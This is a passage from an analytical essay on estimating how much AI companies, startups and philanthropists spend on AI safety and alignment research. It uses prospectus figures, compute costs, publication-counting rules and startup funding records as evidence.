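These estimates would be unnecessary if companies reported safety spending separately in their accounts. Anthropic is a good company to check because it presents itself as safety-focused and has now published detailed finances. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026.

The main cost lines in Anthropic's IPO filing do not separate safety research from other research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three of them. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic spends on running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly computing for training and research, along with the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut cloud platforms take for reselling Claude. Most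 safety research presumably falls under research and development.

Anthropic amended its prospectus twice in November, and none of the reported additions is a safety budget. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment added third-quarter accounts, larger computing commitments and a new warning about how fast AI may speed up the company's research. The second amendment set a price range for the shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) focuses on revenue and costs. A safety figure could still appear in a note to the accounts, so an estimator should search the full filing before concluding that Anthropic discloses no safety budget.

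Other companies have published less information that can be checked. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so its prospectus is not yet public. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose accounts cover a far larger business.

Total research and development spending sets an upper limit on the safety research included in it, but the limit is too high to be useful. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The table's middle estimate for 119 safety staff is about $48 million over six months, less than 1% of that. Anthropic's legal purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", does not justify counting the whole $5.9 billion as safety research.

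Growth in research and development spending is also an unreliable guide to growth in safety spending. Anthropic's research and development spending rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The accounts are consistent with safety spending having grown at the same rate, but also with it having grown only two and a half times because its share of the total fell, for example, from 2% to 1%.

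Some of the largest numbers in the filings are not yearly spending. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments more valuable. The company also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs until 2045. Counting the full value of these commitments in the year Anthropic signed them would repeat the mistake of counting a multi-year grant all at once.

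What a company says about safety may also depend on its audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. When Olson asked about staff numbers, Anthropic had the opposite incentive and objected that her figure was too low. Estimators should be cautious about relying on either kind of statement without a number that outsiders can check.

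### Computing

Computing is probably the largest cost that a headcount estimate leaves out. The multipliers from MIRI and Redwood include only the computing that those non-profits paid for, and a researcher at a leading AI company may use much more.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million more, leaving about $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. If safety research used 1% of that, its computing would cost about $119 million a year at that rate. This is more than the $95 million that the standard formula gives for the salaries, benefits, offices and computing of 119 people.

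It is therefore better to estimate computing separately. For a company's work on research area *a* in year *t*, the formula becomes

C(a, t) = N(a, t) × w × b + K(a, t)

where b covers benefits and overheads but not computing, and K is what the company spends on computing for that area. Adding up the results for every company gives their total in-house spending on the area. If Anthropic had 119 safety staff at $400,000, benefits added 30%, and computing cost $119 million, the total would be about $181 million. That is 3.8 times their salaries, already higher than Redwood's ratio, with nothing yet included for offices or travel.

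Outsiders have little information for estimating K. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Researchers may report the size of the model they trained in a published paper, but they rarely account for all the failed runs that came before, so an estimate based on papers is likely to be too low.

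The price of computing is uncertain too. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, and said that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The estimated cost of an experiment therefore depends on which contract's price the estimator uses. The average price across all contracts is the most sensible choice, because an experiment run on a shared pool of computing can't be linked to a particular contract. The estimate should exclude revenue that the company could have earned by selling the capacity to customers, since the corporate share measures spending.

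In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then, a promise that could have helped with estimating K. Mint describes this as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which could be a much bigger promise. If a company had secured $1 billion of computing to use over four years, a fifth of that would be $200 million, or $50 million a year. If its computing bill later grew to $5 billion a year, the pledge would be worth 1% of the bill, whereas 20% of all its computing would be $1 billion a year.

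OpenAI does not seem to have kept even the narrower promise. It dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. An estimator should treat a computing pledge like the conditional part of a grant, and leave it out of the estimate until there is evidence that researchers used it.

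AI agents make headcount an even weaker guide to spending. Agents are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, with little supervision. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code base, according to the company's filing as reported by Business Today. In its November amendment, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Both statements concern the company's work in general, so they do not show how much agents contribute to alignment research. But alignment researchers also write code and run experiments, so they probably use the same tools.

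As agents take over more of the work, a company can expand its research without hiring anyone. Suppose a company and a non-profit each spend $12 million a year on 20 researchers and another $3 million on computing. The company then starts running agents on a large scale, and its computing bill rises to $30 million. It still employs half of the researchers, but its share of the combined spending has risen from 50% to 74%.

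Non-profits can use agents too, but they may have to pay much more for the same work. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If a non-profit spent $1 million on Claude at typical prices, it would add $1 million to philanthropic spending, while the same work done in-house at Anthropic would add only about $150,000 to corporate spending.

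## Publication counts and author affiliations

Company secrecy makes staff hard to count, and using published papers partly avoids this problem. A paper usually has a date, a topic and a list of authors with their employers, so an estimator can count company and university research in the same way for each area and year. But paper counts measure output rather than spending, and an author's listed employer may not have paid for the work.

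### Building the count

Counting alignment papers first requires deciding which papers qualify. Searching titles and abstracts for keywords takes little effort, but many of the words have other meanings. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) points out that "alignment" can also mean lining up images. Newer studies therefore have a language model read the abstracts, sometimes after a keyword search has shortened the list. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences, kept those with at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then had a model check each match. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained safety keywords and no ethics keywords.

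An estimator can also use citations to find an area's papers, starting with a few that clearly belong to it, then adding the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. This finds work with unfamiliar vocabulary, but it probably favours companies, whose papers attract more citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports a median of 86 citations for AI papers with industry funding, 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder.

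Some estimates start from a list of research groups instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 1,780 safety papers partly from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, because new safety work often appears as blog posts or as preprints, which authors post online before peer review. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out, partly because the same paper may also appear in conference proceedings. A list of labs is good for finding safety research, but it is a poor basis for estimating the corporate share, because whoever compiles the list decides how many companies to include.

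The estimator next sorts the papers into areas, usually by title and abstract, with one area per paper, and then needs each author's employer. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this information from the papers' PDF files, whereas earlier studies relied on databases such as Scopus and Web of Science. Databases can have large gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and had to collect them from the company's website.

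Employers' names also need matching to a register, because authors write them in many ways. Strauss and colleagues used the Research Organization Registry, which gives each institution a permanent identifier. Another method compares the spelling of names. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a study of 115,234 AI papers that used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. This catches typing errors but handles abbreviations poorly. "MIT" is only two changes from "MIRI", a different employer, but many changes from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

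Mergers can distort trends in publication counts even when every affiliation name is matched correctly. Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind alone until April 2023, when it merged with Google Brain, another large research group, and counted the combined Google DeepMind from then on. The company's count could therefore have risen in 2023 without any increase in research.

Papers with no readable affiliation are another source of bias. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, found that a nontrivial fraction of the papers labelled "unknown" were collaborations between universities and companies. Suppose a sample has 60 papers with only university authors, 20 with a company author and 20 unknown. Dropping the unknown papers gives a corporate share of 25%, but if half of them have a company author, the true share is 30%.

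When a paper appeared both as a preprint and in a journal or conference, Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed version, which may carry a later year. A company report that never went through peer review keeps its original date. Data for the latest year are also often incomplete. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 data lack two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, whose proceedings were not yet in the official records. Those two conferences published 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva's set of ten conferences, so leaving them out could make a growing field appear to shrink.

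### How the counting rule changes the answer

Many papers have authors from both companies and universities, and the estimator needs a rule for dividing them. Fractional counting splits each paper equally among its authors. If paper *i* has n authors, and k of them work for companies, the companies receive k/n of the paper. The corporate share of publications in area *a* and year *t* is then

B(a, t) = Σ (k / n) / Q(a, t)

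where the sum covers every paper in the area that year and Q is the number of papers. Every paper counts once in total, however many institutions took part.

The table applies four rules to three papers, each with four authors from companies and universities.

| Rule | One company author, listed last | One company author, listed first | Three company authors, university author first | Corporate share of the three papers |
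|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 42% |
| Any company author | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| First author | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| More than half the authors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

All four rules have a reasonable purpose. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts papers with at least one industry author, which is a good measure of how much research involves companies. Delaney and colleagues used the first author, along with papers on the companies' own websites, to find work that clearly belonged to one company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. This warns readers about a possible interest without flagging every paper with a single company co-author.

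The percentage of papers with an industry author is a poor measure of how much of the research companies did, because some of those papers also have academic authors. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that 87% of 161 papers on companies' responsible-AI practices have an academic author and about 20% have an industry author. These add up to about 107% because papers with both are counted twice.

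The any-author rule also tends to raise the measured corporate share as teams get larger. If a tenth of all authors work for companies and teams form at random, 27% of three-author papers and 47% of six-author papers will have a company author. The real effect is weaker because researchers mostly work with colleagues in their own sector. *Structural shifts* found that papers with both academic and industry authors appeared only about 23% to 37% as often as random mixing would produce. Still, anyone using this rule should check whether the average team has grown before treating a rising share as evidence of a shift toward companies.

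Measuring corporate authorship requires a rule for authors with two employers. Gyevnár works at Carnegie Mellon University, while Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. Their paper is 0% corporate if Kasirzadeh counts as a university author, 50% if she counts as a company author, and 25% if she counts as half of each. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one institution, giving priority to the companies and universities in their study. This rule doesn't determine how to classify Kasirzadeh, because both of her employers are in the study.

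Of these rules, fractional counting comes closest to showing how spending is divided, but it assumes that every author did the same amount of work. A researcher who spent a year on the experiments counts as much as one who commented on a draft. Calculating the share under the first-author rule as well is therefore a useful check. If the direction of a trend depends on which rule is used, the papers alone are weak evidence of a shift.

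### What three AI companies published, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues made the best-known count of company safety papers. They looked for research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers by reading through the companies' websites and searching for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They assigned each paper to a single category by hand and checked their choices with a language model.

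| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
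| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for theoretical reasons | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple examples of dangerous behaviour to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
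| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

These percentages describe how three companies divided their published safety work among research areas. They do not show what share of each area's papers came from companies, because the study has no comparison group of papers by non-profits or universities. The companies' 31 papers on human feedback would be half of the total if other researchers had also published 31 in the same period, but 9% if others had published 310.

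The study also pools 31 months into one total, so it gives no yearly trend. A trend would have been hard to see in most categories anyway because the counts are so small. Model organisms, for example, has only one paper. The totals also depended on the search, and a code error left relevant papers out of an earlier version. The researchers corrected this in September 2024, but the text still attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, although the category now has 19. The 17 is probably left over from the earlier version.

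A zero in the table can result from the search method. Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had published tests of how well AI systems cooperate. Delaney and colleagues explain that their data excluded such papers because some had a first author who worked elsewhere, some were not linked from DeepMind's website, and some had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of the search terms. The absence of control papers is therefore evidence that the three companies had published little under that name by mid-2024. It is weaker evidence about what their staff were working on, and it does not cover the two years since.

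### Companies and universities compared, 2020 to early 2025

Strauss and colleagues include a comparison group, which Delaney and colleagues lack, but it consists only of universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

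| Measure | University safety papers | Company safety papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Fractional count | 438 | 255 | 37% |

Fractional counting raises the companies' share because the university papers had more co-authors from outside the eleven institutions. This outweighs the credit that companies lose on papers with only one company author. On average, the universities received 55% of the credit for each of their papers and the companies received 67%. The remaining credit, equivalent to 485 papers, goes to institutions that the study does not track.

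Across all the generative AI papers, the companies wrote 30% by fractional count but received 60% of the citations. Citations measure influence, and a few famous papers can dominate the total. For example, the data lack OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, compared with a recorded total of 17,709 for all of OpenAI's papers. Citation counts should not enter an estimate of spending, because the number of citations a paper receives does not change what it cost to produce.

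Strauss and colleagues sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Over the period, company research concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and work in both areas accelerated notably. Companies paid less attention to ethics and bias over time. Policy and governance remained a low priority throughout, as did risks that appear after a product's release. The alignment category includes work on making models helpful to users, so some of its growth may be product research classified as safety work.

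This is evidence that companies changed what they publish, but it does not establish that their share of alignment research rose, because the number of alignment papers from other institutions could have grown faster. Measuring a shift would require fractional counts for companies and for all other institutions, in each category and year.

The 37% depends on which institutions the researchers chose, so it is not a corporate share of the whole field either. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers on generative AI. Leaving it out would reduce the company share of generative AI papers from 30% to 13%, while adding one more university the size of Carnegie Mellon would reduce it to 26%. Most of the organisations that philanthropists pay to do alignment research, including Redwood Research, FAR.AI and MIRI, are missing except where their staff wrote papers with someone at one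 of the eleven institutions. Papers taken from OpenAlex, including all the university papers, also had to mention a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, which probably excludes much of the universities' mathematical theory.

Companies' share of papers equals their share of spending only if a company paper costs as much as a university paper. Companies pay higher salaries and use more computing, so their papers probably cost more. If each company paper cost three times as much, the companies' 37% of these safety papers would account for 64% of the spending.

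### Counts from 2026

Silva's study comes closer to covering a whole field, at least within conferences. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, regardless of who wrote them. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so the share of papers on safety grew less steeply, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Reporting only the 38-fold rise in papers would mix growth in safety research with growth in AI research generally.

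The study found 2,182 safety papers, including 761 on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 398 on alignment training, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations and 2 on control. The last two counts are probably low because much new safety work appears only as preprints and blog posts. Two conference papers are too few to give a meaningful corporate share for control. Silva chose a narrow definition of safety that excludes general work on reliability, whereas Roytburg and Miller's includes robustness and explainability.

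Language models can classify borderline papers differently. When a second model repeated part of Silva's work, its decisions about which papers to keep at the first screening matched the originals 98% of the time. The match fell to 85% on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main concerns. Silva coded the papers for topic, methods, evidence and the harms they mention. Adding the authors' employers would let researchers calculate the yearly corporate share of papers in the larger areas.

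AI research in general shows why such a series would need careful reading. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers empirical papers at five AI conferences. The share with an industry author was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but it had fallen notably from a peak between 2018 and 2021. Companies were probably sending less of their AI research to conferences, since they were not cutting back on the research itself in those years.

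### From affiliation to funder

An author's affiliation can mislead about who funded a paper. Strauss and colleagues' own study counts as corporate under the any-author rule because one author, Tim O'Reilly, lists the publisher O'Reilly Media alongside a non-profit research council. But the study acknowledges funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

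Counting papers by affiliation can also understate corporate funding, because companies fund research at universities. A university researcher who wrote a paper with one of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, for example, would normally list only the university. Gnewuch and Ruas mention an earlier study of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top AI journals, which found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Such a tie may be a past job or an unrelated grant, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the company paid for the paper. But the figure suggests that a university address is weak evidence of independence from company money.

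Fellowships also separate the employer from the funder. Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics and lists that programme as an affiliation. This identifies the host, but an estimator would have to find out who funds the programme. A doctoral student on a company fellowship may list only a university, in which case the count omits the company's contribution.

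When authors change jobs, philanthropically funded research can be miscounted as corporate. Suppose a researcher spends two years on a foundation-funded project at a university, joins an AI company and publishes the results three months later. If the paper lists only the new employer, the whole project is counted as corporate. This may be common, since one study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Comparing each author's affiliation with those on their papers from the previous two years would identify many such cases. Résumés can help identify the rest. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity* lists a study of language-processing research that combined 78,187 papers with 701 authors' résumés.

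Funding acknowledgements are a more direct source. Gnewuch and Ruas used them to classify 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. They extracted funders' names from Scopus, manually checked funders with more than ten papers, and matched the rest to a list of known companies. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The other 39% had no recorded funder. The industry share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

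The main weakness is the large group of papers with no recorded funder. Authors sometimes omit acknowledgements, and a company's employees often have no grant to acknowledge, so research that a company paid for entirely may appear unfunded. In machine learning, where most safety research appears, 53% of papers had no recorded funder. The Scopus data also lacked NeurIPS, the largest conference in Silva's set. Authors seldom state the value of in-kind support, such as free computing or access to a model, which may be worth more than the grant. The 10% is therefore best treated as a minimum.

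Matching names can cause errors here as well. Gnewuch and Ruas's automatic step classifies a funder as industry if its name contains that of a known company. In their own paper, they thank the VW Foundation, an independent charity despite its name. Name matching alone could count such a charity as corporate, though a person checking the list would probably notice the error.

An estimator can combine affiliations and acknowledgements by correcting for both kinds of error. Let B be the corporate share by affiliation, u the fraction of non-company work that companies pay for, and v the fraction of company work that other funders pay for. The share by funder is then

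B × (1 − v) + (1 − B) × u

Suppose 37% of papers come from companies, companies pay for 10% of the research done elsewhere, and other funders pay for 5% of the research done at companies. The company-funded share is then 41%. If companies pay for 30% of the research done elsewhere, it rises to 54%. To estimate these two funding rates for an alignment area, one could take a random sample of perhaps 100 papers, read the acknowledgements, and contact the authors when there are none. The sample should cover several years, because a change in either rate could produce a trend on its own.

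### Research that companies do not publish

None of these corrections accounts for work that never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. Some techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them would help competitors or foreign governments. Others would help attackers if published. Staff may also not want to spend time writing a paper.

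These reasons apply more strongly to some areas than others. Interpretability results are relatively harmless to publish, while a paper on defending a model against attacks can help attackers get past the defences. Delaney and colleagues' table lists 10 papers on robustness and 19 on interpretability, but companies probably spend more on robustness, relative to interpretability, than these counts imply. They considered companies' incentives partly to allow for unpublished work, but the amount of that work cannot be calculated from incentives.

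Publication counts also depend on which documents are included. Strauss and colleagues included research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI but left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and the safety tests they ran on it. Much of a company's work on evaluations may appear only there. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI released its GPT-4 technical report outside the conferences, as Meta did with its LLaMA model.

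The amount that companies publish also changes over time. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and they point to its move from pure research towards building the Gemini models. Corporate spending on safety research has fallen if researchers have moved to product work, but not if they are doing the same safety work and publishing less of it.

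If companies published only half of their safety research between 2020 and early 2025, while universities published all of theirs, including the unpublished work would raise the companies' fractional count from 255 to 510 and their share of the combined research from 37% to 54%. A falling publication rate can also make paper counts fall while research grows. If a company doubles its research on an area but publishes 30% of it instead of 80%, its paper count drops by a quarter.

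Staff numbers are a partial check on publication counts. If a company's staff in an area grows from 20 to 40 in a year while its output falls from 20 papers to 16, the company has probably become more secretive or taken on longer projects. In that case, headcount is the better basis for estimating its spending, but the papers are still useful for identifying who works on what.

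## Startup financing records

An alignment startup may publish few papers and have too few staff to count reliably, but it usually announces the money it raises from investors. These announcements are the main public evidence of how much venture investors add to the corporate share. As with grants, an estimator has to convert the amounts into yearly research spending.

### What a record contains

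A financing record typically gives the date, amount, lead investor and name of the round. Companies usually raise a seed round first, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. Some records also include a valuation, which is the price investors put on the whole company rather than money it can spend. Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that builds interpretability tools, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

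Most records begin as a company's own announcement, which journalists and commercial databases then repeat. The Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026), for example, credits WitnessAI, an AI security company, as its source. The raising.fi database entry *Goodfire* lists total funding of $207 million, exactly the sum of the three rounds that Goodfire announced. The same figure may therefore appear in several places but come from a single source.

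Securities filings are a partial check. An American company that sells shares privately usually has to file a short notice, called Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It states how much the company has sold so far, but does not name the investors. British companies file yearly accounts. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a page of company information, shows that the London alignment startup Conjecture files accounts of a type open to small companies, which need no audit. Small companies can leave the profit and loss account out of the public copy, but two successive balance sheets still allow a rough estimate:

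Yearly spending = cash at start + money raised + revenue − cash at end

If a company's cash falls from $18 million to $11 million in a year when it earns $1 million and raises nothing, it has spent about $8 million. Unpaid bills and loans complicate the calculation, but the result is much closer to yearly spending than the size of a funding round is.

### From a round to a yearly figure

For a startup with no public accounts, the estimator has to assume how long each funding round will last. Suppose a company raises $50 million and expects to spend it over 30 months, or $20 million a year. If the round closes on 1 July, the company spends $10 million in the first calendar year and $20 million in each of the next two. If 40% of that spending goes to interpretability research, the company adds $8 million to corporate spending on that area in each full year.

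The thirty-month spending period is a guess, and the date of the next round does not show how long the money lasted. Startups usually raise money before the last round runs out, so dividing a round by the time until the next one tends to overstate how fast they spent it. The same calculation can understate a startup's total spending if it also spends revenue from customers. The company may also receive less than the announced amount if some of the money buys shares from existing shareholders.

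Goodfire's announcements are detailed enough to show how much the assumption matters. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the first round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, on 15 August 2024. Menlo Ventures led the second, which was to pay for research and for Ember, the company's main product at the time, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the third, a $150 million round led by B Capital. The table spreads each round evenly from the day of its announcement and leaves out revenue and any later rounds.

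| Year | Booked when announced | Spread over 18 months | Spread over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 2025 | $50 million | $28 million | $17 million |
| 2026 | $150 million | $117 million | $77 million |
| 2027 | $0 | $60 million | $76 million |

All three methods show rapid growth up to 2026, so we can be fairly certain that spending grew quickly. The level of spending is less certain, because the 2026 estimate is 50% higher if the money lasts 18 months instead of 30. A count of Goodfire's staff would help to choose between these two durations.

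Errors in the records matter much less. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) dates the second round to 17 April 2025 and puts it six months after the first, but the gap was eight months. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* reports that Menlo made its seed investment through a fund it runs jointly with Anthropic, a detail missing from the seed announcement. Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* gives total funding of $209 million, which is $2 million more than the announced rounds, but this 1% difference can't change any conclusion.

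Anthropic also invested directly in Goodfire's second round. An estimator should treat that investment like a regrant, leaving it out of Anthropic's safety spending and counting only what Goodfire spends. The size of Anthropic's investment doesn't affect the overall corporate share of the round, because venture firms also count as corporate, but it would affect a separate figure for AI companies.

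None of the announcements divides the money by purpose. Goodfire describes training and monitoring models for customers, scientific discovery, and basic interpretability research. It reports halving a language model's rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and finding a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. All of this work uses interpretability, but a narrow definition of alignment research would exclude the Alzheimer's work. If half of Goodfire's spending counted as alignment research, the 2026 figure would fall to between $38 million and $59 million.

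### Conjecture

Conjecture's finances are harder to convert because its rounds are poorly documented. When it announced its launch in April 2022, it named investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, but gave no amount. One outside account from 2023 put its venture capital funding at about $25 million, while another listed only about $10 million in known funding, raised mainly from commercial investors in 2022. Both could be right if Conjecture raised more money without announcing it.

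Without dates for the rounds, $25 million could mean $12.5 million a year for two years or about $6 million a year for four. Headcount narrows the range a little. Conjecture had at least 22 employees in 2023, which comes to $8.8 million a year at a full cost of $400,000 each. About a third were thought to be working on products, which leaves roughly $6 million for research. An estimate can use either the headcount or the financing, but adding them would count Conjecture twice. McAleese's $32 million estimate for company safety teams already includes Conjecture.

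Even an accurate funding total for Conjecture would not show when the company moved money between research areas. In November 2022 it turned from interpretability to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. Several of its interpretability researchers later left. Corporate spending on interpretability presumably fell as a result, even though no investor had withdrawn and the company had not raised a new round. Papers and staff lists are the only way to date such a change.

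Conjecture's accounts may also cover more than its own research. It was the legal host for the London programmes of ARENA and MATS, which train alignment researchers. If the programmes' grants passed through Conjecture's bank account, an estimate of corporate funding based on its balance sheets would include some philanthropic money.

### Leap Labs and mixed funding

When a startup has both grants and investors, a single funding figure can mislead. Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs as a for-profit company to build interpretability tools for any kind of model. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the successor to Gavin's review, lists its funders as the venture firms Speedinvest and Ride Home and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, but gives only one figure, $425,000. Splitting this equally among the four would credit venture investors with half, whatever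 they actually contributed.

Counting the $425,000 reported for Leap Labs as venture funding would almost certainly be wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a grant of $230,000, and AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* records one of $195,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in April 2023. The two grants add up to exactly $425,000, so the figure probably contains no venture money.

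Extruct's *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, a commercial database entry, lists a $3 million seed round led by the venture capital firm Speedinvest but omits both grants. It dates the round to 1 January 2023, more than three months before the Long-Term Future Fund paid Rumbelow to start the organisation, so the date may be a placeholder used because only the year was known. If the amount is right, philanthropists provided 12% of the company's $3.4 million, compared with 50% and 100% under the other two approaches.

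The safest way to split mixed funding is to assign each funder the amount listed in its own records and give the remainder to the other investors. If a foundation's database lists a $1.5 million investment in a $10 million round, and the other investors are venture firms, the round is 85% corporate. Often the foundation's amount is missing. If a venture firm led the round and invested more than anyone else, the foundation provided at most half, so the corporate share should be reported as a range from 50% to nearly 100%.

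Who paid for a particular piece of research also depends on how a company's funding is assigned to its spending. Suppose a company with Leap Labs' mix of funding spends $1 million in a year, including $300,000 on interpretability. If every dollar it spends has the same mix, philanthropists paid for about $37,000 of the interpretability work, and the corporate share is 88%. If the grants were for interpretability and the company spent them on that first, philanthropists paid for all $300,000, and the corporate share is zero. The second rule is better when a grant has a stated research purpose, as Open Philanthropy's did, provided that the company would not have done the same work with its investors' money. If it would have, the grant in effect paid for something else.

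Leap Labs also resembles, on a very small scale, the shift from grants to investment. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Rumbelow planned for commercial applications to sustain long-term research. The applications have since become more prominent. At its launch, Leap Labs called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest". Speedinvest's *Leap Labs* now describes the company as a provider of automated data exploration tools for scientific research, built on interpretability. An estimator who classified the company by its founding aims and never updated the classification could keep counting its spending as alignment research long after most of the work had changed.

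### Companies that sell AI security and testing

Startups that protect businesses' AI systems raise large sums, and a search for "AI safety" will find many of them. WitnessAI, which helps companies monitor and control their use of AI, raised $27.5 million in May 2024 and $58 million in early 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that the 2026 money is for expanding its product and its sales and marketing, and mentions no research programme. Schwartz (2025), in *Former Airbnb engineer raises $25 million for AI security platform Teleskope*, reports that Teleskope had 29 employees and 23 customers.

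The WitnessAI and Teleskope rounds average about $33 million a year over 30 months. If philanthropists spent $20 million a year on the same area and nobody else spent anything, counting all the startup money as safety research would give a corporate share of 62%. If only a tenth of the startup money paid for research, the share would be 14%. The lower fraction seems more plausible for companies growing this fast by selling software, though neither record shows how much went to research. Product engineers may make customers safer by applying known methods to their data, but this isn't research because it produces no new knowledge about AI systems.

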